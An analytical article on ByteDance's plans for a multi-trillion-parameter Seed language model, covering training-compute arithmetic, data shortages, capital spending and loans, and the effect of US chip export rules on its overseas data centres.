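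Pre-training typically takes three to six months, the Financial Times said, so a run under way on 7 August should finish by early February 2027 if nothing goes wrong. On 3 December Zhu said ByteDance wanted to concentrate its resources so that Seed's next base model could be larger, but he gave no size or date. The model seems to be unfinished, though his remark doesn't show whether training has begun.

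Even with 10 trillion parameters, ByteDance's model would not be far larger than all its rivals. Industry estimates cited by the Financial Times put Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion parameters and Fable 5 at about 5 trillion, although Anthropic publishes no figures. Elon Musk's xAI has enlarged the model behind its Grok chatbot from 500 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, and Musk has said the next one will have 6 trillion.

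ByteDance's confidence in larger models comes partly from Seedance. In 2025 most video teams believed that enlarging pre-training would bring little further improvement, and turned to post-training. Seed enlarged pre-training instead, and after almost a year of work it produced Seedance 2.0, which has 200 billion parameters according to 陈 and 高. Zeng had argued for this size and Wu had supported it, so the plan Wu backed probably led to Seedance 2.0. The time between the reported dispute and the release is short, but the dispute may have taken place earlier than 36Kr's account suggests.

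A language model is a harder test of the same approach. Seedance needed a core algorithm team of only about a dozen people, and video models demand less of the chips that serve users. A language model with trillions of parameters needs far more data and more kinds of it, larger-scale engineering, and close cooperation between departments.

### Why total size does not set the cost of training

The number of parameters in a headline says little about what a mixture-of-experts model costs to train. The computation for pre-training is roughly

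C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. In the forward pass each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass needs about twice as much work, which makes 2 + 4.

ByteDance has not published the number of active parameters in its planned model, so the figures below are for four hypothetical models, each with 5 trillion parameters in total.

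| Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion (2%) | 50 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 billion (2%) | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 500 billion (10%) | 50 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 trillion (100%) | 50 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

The computation these models need varies by a factor of 50. The third model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, the same share as Seed-Thinking-v1.5.

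A laboratory with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 63 days to train the model that needs the least computation if it used 55% of the chips' capacity, about the rate Zhu gave for MegaScale. With chips a sixth as fast, training would take more than a year.

A model's total size determines how much memory it needs, because the chips have to hold every parameter, including those a given token doesn't use. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters fill 5,000 gigabytes, or 50 chips with 100 gigabytes apiece. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores running averages that it uses to adjust the parameters. That comes to 800 chips before they process any text. The chips must also constantly pass tokens to one another, because the sub-networks a token needs may be on different machines.

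Zhu said a larger base model is worthwhile because it can pick up valuable signals that appear only sparsely in the training data. Small models may do well at everyday tasks, but he thinks they reach their limit early on unusual ones. Seed2.0 is weak in less common knowledge, which fits his argument, but it also has trouble with long coding jobs, which a larger model would not necessarily fix.

### The data a larger model needs

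Zhu said that training a big model makes sense only with much more high-quality data, which ByteDance is short of. In November Zhang told staff that Seed still had less pre-training data than the top overseas laboratories, and that this was the problem that most needed attention.

Zhu said the frontier labs' total, which the industry puts at nearly 200 trillion tokens, was several times that of Chinese companies. City News Service reports a much larger gap, with Seed's data sets "orders of magnitude smaller". That is almost certainly an exaggeration, because two orders of magnitude below 200 trillion is 2 trillion tokens, and Seed had already used 12 trillion for the modest Seed-OSS models in 2025.

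Much of the missing data is synthetic, which makes the data gap partly a gap in computing power. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, so generation costs about 2 × N × D. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, producing the 1,000 trillion tokens that Zhu thought 100 trillion good ones might require takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10²⁶ operations,

nearly seven times as much as training the cheapest model in the table. Using a generator with 20 billion active parameters would cut the bill to 4 × 10²⁵, which is still more than that training run.

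Skill can reduce this cost. A laboratory that keeps one token in five instead of one in ten needs to generate only half as many. Zhu said the frontier labs know more about making synthetic data and also spend more on it. ByteDance has to learn how mostly by experiment, because it bans distillation and so can't use a rival's model to generate the data.

### Capital spending from 2024 to 2026

ByteDance is a private company, and the published figures for its capital spending come mostly from unnamed people. In the table, the 2024 figure is from 字母榜, and the two infrastructure budgets are from a South China Morning Post report that The Decoder summarised in *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. The other figures are from a May 2026 Bloomberg story, which The Straits Times published as *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*. The amount in that headline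 is in Singapore dollars.

| Year | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 80 billion yuan ($11 billion) | Estimate of capital spending |
| 2025 | About $25 billion | Capital spending |
| 2026 | 160 billion yuan ($24 billion) | Early budget for AI infrastructure |
| 2026 | Over 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | The same budget, raised by May |
| 2026 | Up to $70 billion | Capital spending under discussion |
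| 2027 | About $100 billion | Under discussion, if conditions are good |

Sources disagree about whether the $70 billion covers one year or three. City News Service reported in November that ByteDance would invest up to that amount over the next three years, but Bloomberg's sources said in May that it was for 2026 alone. Bloomberg repeated the one-year figure in September, in The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia's second-largest in 2026* (2026). Spread over three years, $70 billion is about $23 billion a year, slightly less than ByteDance spent in 2025, which doesn't fit a push to catch up. Unless Zhang was talking about a narrower budget, the three-year version is a mistake.

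But the $70 billion is an upper limit that ByteDance has not committed to spending. The company adjusts the figure at least every quarter, and one of Bloomberg's sources expected 400 billion to 500 billion yuan, or about $59 billion to $73 billion. The lower figure of 200 billion yuan may cover only AI infrastructure, or Bloomberg may have learned of a later plan. 字母榜's calculation that spending had risen six- or sevenfold in two years assumes ByteDance spends the full $70 billion. If it spends 200 billion yuan, that will be two and a half times the 2024 level.

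ByteDance outspends its Chinese rivals by either measure. Tencent's capital spending was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, and Alibaba's was 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend as much as $725 billion in 2026, an average of about $181 billion each. Data centres cost much less to build in China, so the difference in computing capacity is probably smaller than the difference in spending.

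ByteDance can pay for much of this itself. Bloomberg's sources put its 2025 profit at roughly $50 billion. Exame's *Na China sem ChatGPT e Claude, a IA favorita* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that net profit fell by more than 70% that year, a drop the company attributed mainly to accounting adjustments related to its AI investments. The two figures must be based on different measures of profit, because a 70% fall to $50 billion would mean that ByteDance had earned over $160 billion in 2024.

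ByteDance also signed a loan for $29.6 billion in September 2026, having asked for $20 billion. Chinese banks provided 64% of it, according to Chuang in *ICBC, HSBC among major lenders on ByteDance's $30 billion financing*. ByteDance pledged no assets as security, and the opening interest margin is lower than on its 2024 loan.

Sales of AI models are still small beside these sums. Volcano Engine took in about 15 billion yuan in 2025 and aims for more than 40 billion in 2026. Forty billion is a tenth of the low end of the capital spending range given by Bloomberg's source. Use of the Doubao models grew from 120 trillion tokens in March to 180 trillion in June, but ByteDance had planned for at least 250 trillion by then. 陈 and 高 add that more than half of the tokens came from the video and image models, and that growth slowed as demand from makers of short dramas levelled off. A better language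 model would give Volcano Engine something to sell besides video and image generation.

### Chips that money may not buy

The US and Chinese governments both limit what ByteDance can do with this budget. The United States bars sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. In November 2025 The Information reported that Chinese regulators had forbidden ByteDance to use Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips that year than any other Chinese company.

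One way ByteDance got around both limits was to train models in Southeast Asian data centres, where it rented Nvidia chips owned by companies from other countries. On 16 November 2026 the American government moved to close this route. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence to buy advanced AI chips. Data centres anywhere in the world that already lease significant computing power to Chinese firms have 90 days to get a separate licence, The Straits Times reported in *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*. The 90 days end in about mid-February 2027.

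The rule has an exception that helps TikTok but not Seed. Data centres that meet reporting requirements may still provide computing power for systems that only rank or recommend content. The exception excludes systems that generate text, images, video or software, according to Veja's *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok*.

Banks reacted within days by freezing work on a $480 million loan to Aolani, a Singapore company that wanted to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use remotely in Malaysia. Some of the bankers considered the deal dead, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance*. Other banks delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites also serve ByteDance.

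In Brazil, the rule delayed a $1.2 billion loan for a 300-megawatt data centre at the port of Pecém, part of what would be ByteDance's largest data centre project outside China. Lianhe Zaobao's *美AI新出口管制措施影响字节巴西数据中心项目融资* reports that the lenders had expected to complete the loan in November, but some have to repeat their internal approvals. Construction continues. The borrower is the developer, Omnia, and ByteDance has agreed to use the site's capacity.

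These delays don't affect ByteDance's own $29.6 billion loan, but the company may struggle to spend it as intended. One source told Reuters that the money was for projects outside China, according to Outlook Business' *ByteDance Secures $29.6 Bn Loan From Nearly 30 Banks For AI Expansion*. ByteDance signed the loan two months before the American rule. It can still put up buildings and power lines in Thailand or Brazil, but the operators there need American permission to install advanced chips.

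The alternative is to train on Chinese chips. Zhu said that they may provide crucial support for large-scale training in future, and that pre-training Seed-OSS on them had prepared ByteDance for bigger runs on the next generation. Seed-OSS was a fairly small test. It has 36 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what any model in the table above needed. A larger run uses more chips for longer, so breakdowns are more frequent and connections between machines matter more. Seed-OSS shows that ByteDance's software works on Chinese hardware, but it doesn't show that the hardware can train a model of 5 trillion parameters.

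Chinese chips can help sooner with inference, the running of finished models. In June 2026 ByteDance was in talks to buy inference chips from the Shanghai company Iluvatar CoreX and was considering a similar deal with Baidu. It also agreed to buy millions of chips from the American company Qualcomm for its agent services. ByteDance could use any Nvidia chips no longer needed to run Doubao for training.

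### Whether money matters more than Wu

ByteDance's leaders put computing power first. Zhu said the company believes in the "Bitter Lesson", the argument that general methods using more computation eventually beat clever designs built on human knowledge. He said the underlying logic of large models is exchanging computation for intelligence. ByteDance has declined to invest in other general-purpose model companies so that it can keep its resources for Seed. On this view, Wu's appointment matters less than his budget, and any competent head with enough chips and data would get similar results.

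The ranking of Chinese laboratories is the best evidence that spending does not decide which one leads. ByteDance has more computing power than any other Chinese company, according to 陈 and 高, but Moonshot, which is far smaller, made a better language model. 字母榜 draws the same conclusion from Seed's large staff.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Capital spending also pays for the machines that run TikTok and serve Doubao's hundreds of millions of users, and ByteDance doesn't publish how much of its capacity Seed can use for training. Money spent on a data centre in 2026 may not help a model until 2027 or later. Moonshot may also have saved computation through distillation, if the American accusations are right.

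Lack of resources explains more of Seed's gap with the American laboratories. Seed is trying to match companies that have better chips and several times as much data, and it would face those disadvantages under any leader. Zhang's date of 2029 or later makes most sense as an estimate of how long Seed will need to overcome them.

Good research still lets a company do more with the same number of chips. By Zhu's figure, Hyper-Connections sped up training 1.8-fold, reaching the same point with about 44% less training. For that part of the work, the method helped nearly as much as doubling the number of chips. The savings from such methods grow with the budget. If ByteDance spent $10 billion a year on training, a method that saved 20% would be worth $2 billion, far more than the company could plausibly pay any one researcher.

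This is a strong argument for hiring excellent people, but a weaker one for crediting Wu in particular. Hyper-Connections predates his arrival. His contribution would come from choosing which ideas to test at full size and which teams get the chips, and a wrong choice on a 5-trillion-parameter model could waste months of training that ByteDance can't easily repeat. He would not be making those choices alone, because ByteDance has put Xiang and Shen in charge of its most expensive language model, and they joined long before Wu, in 2016 and 2018.
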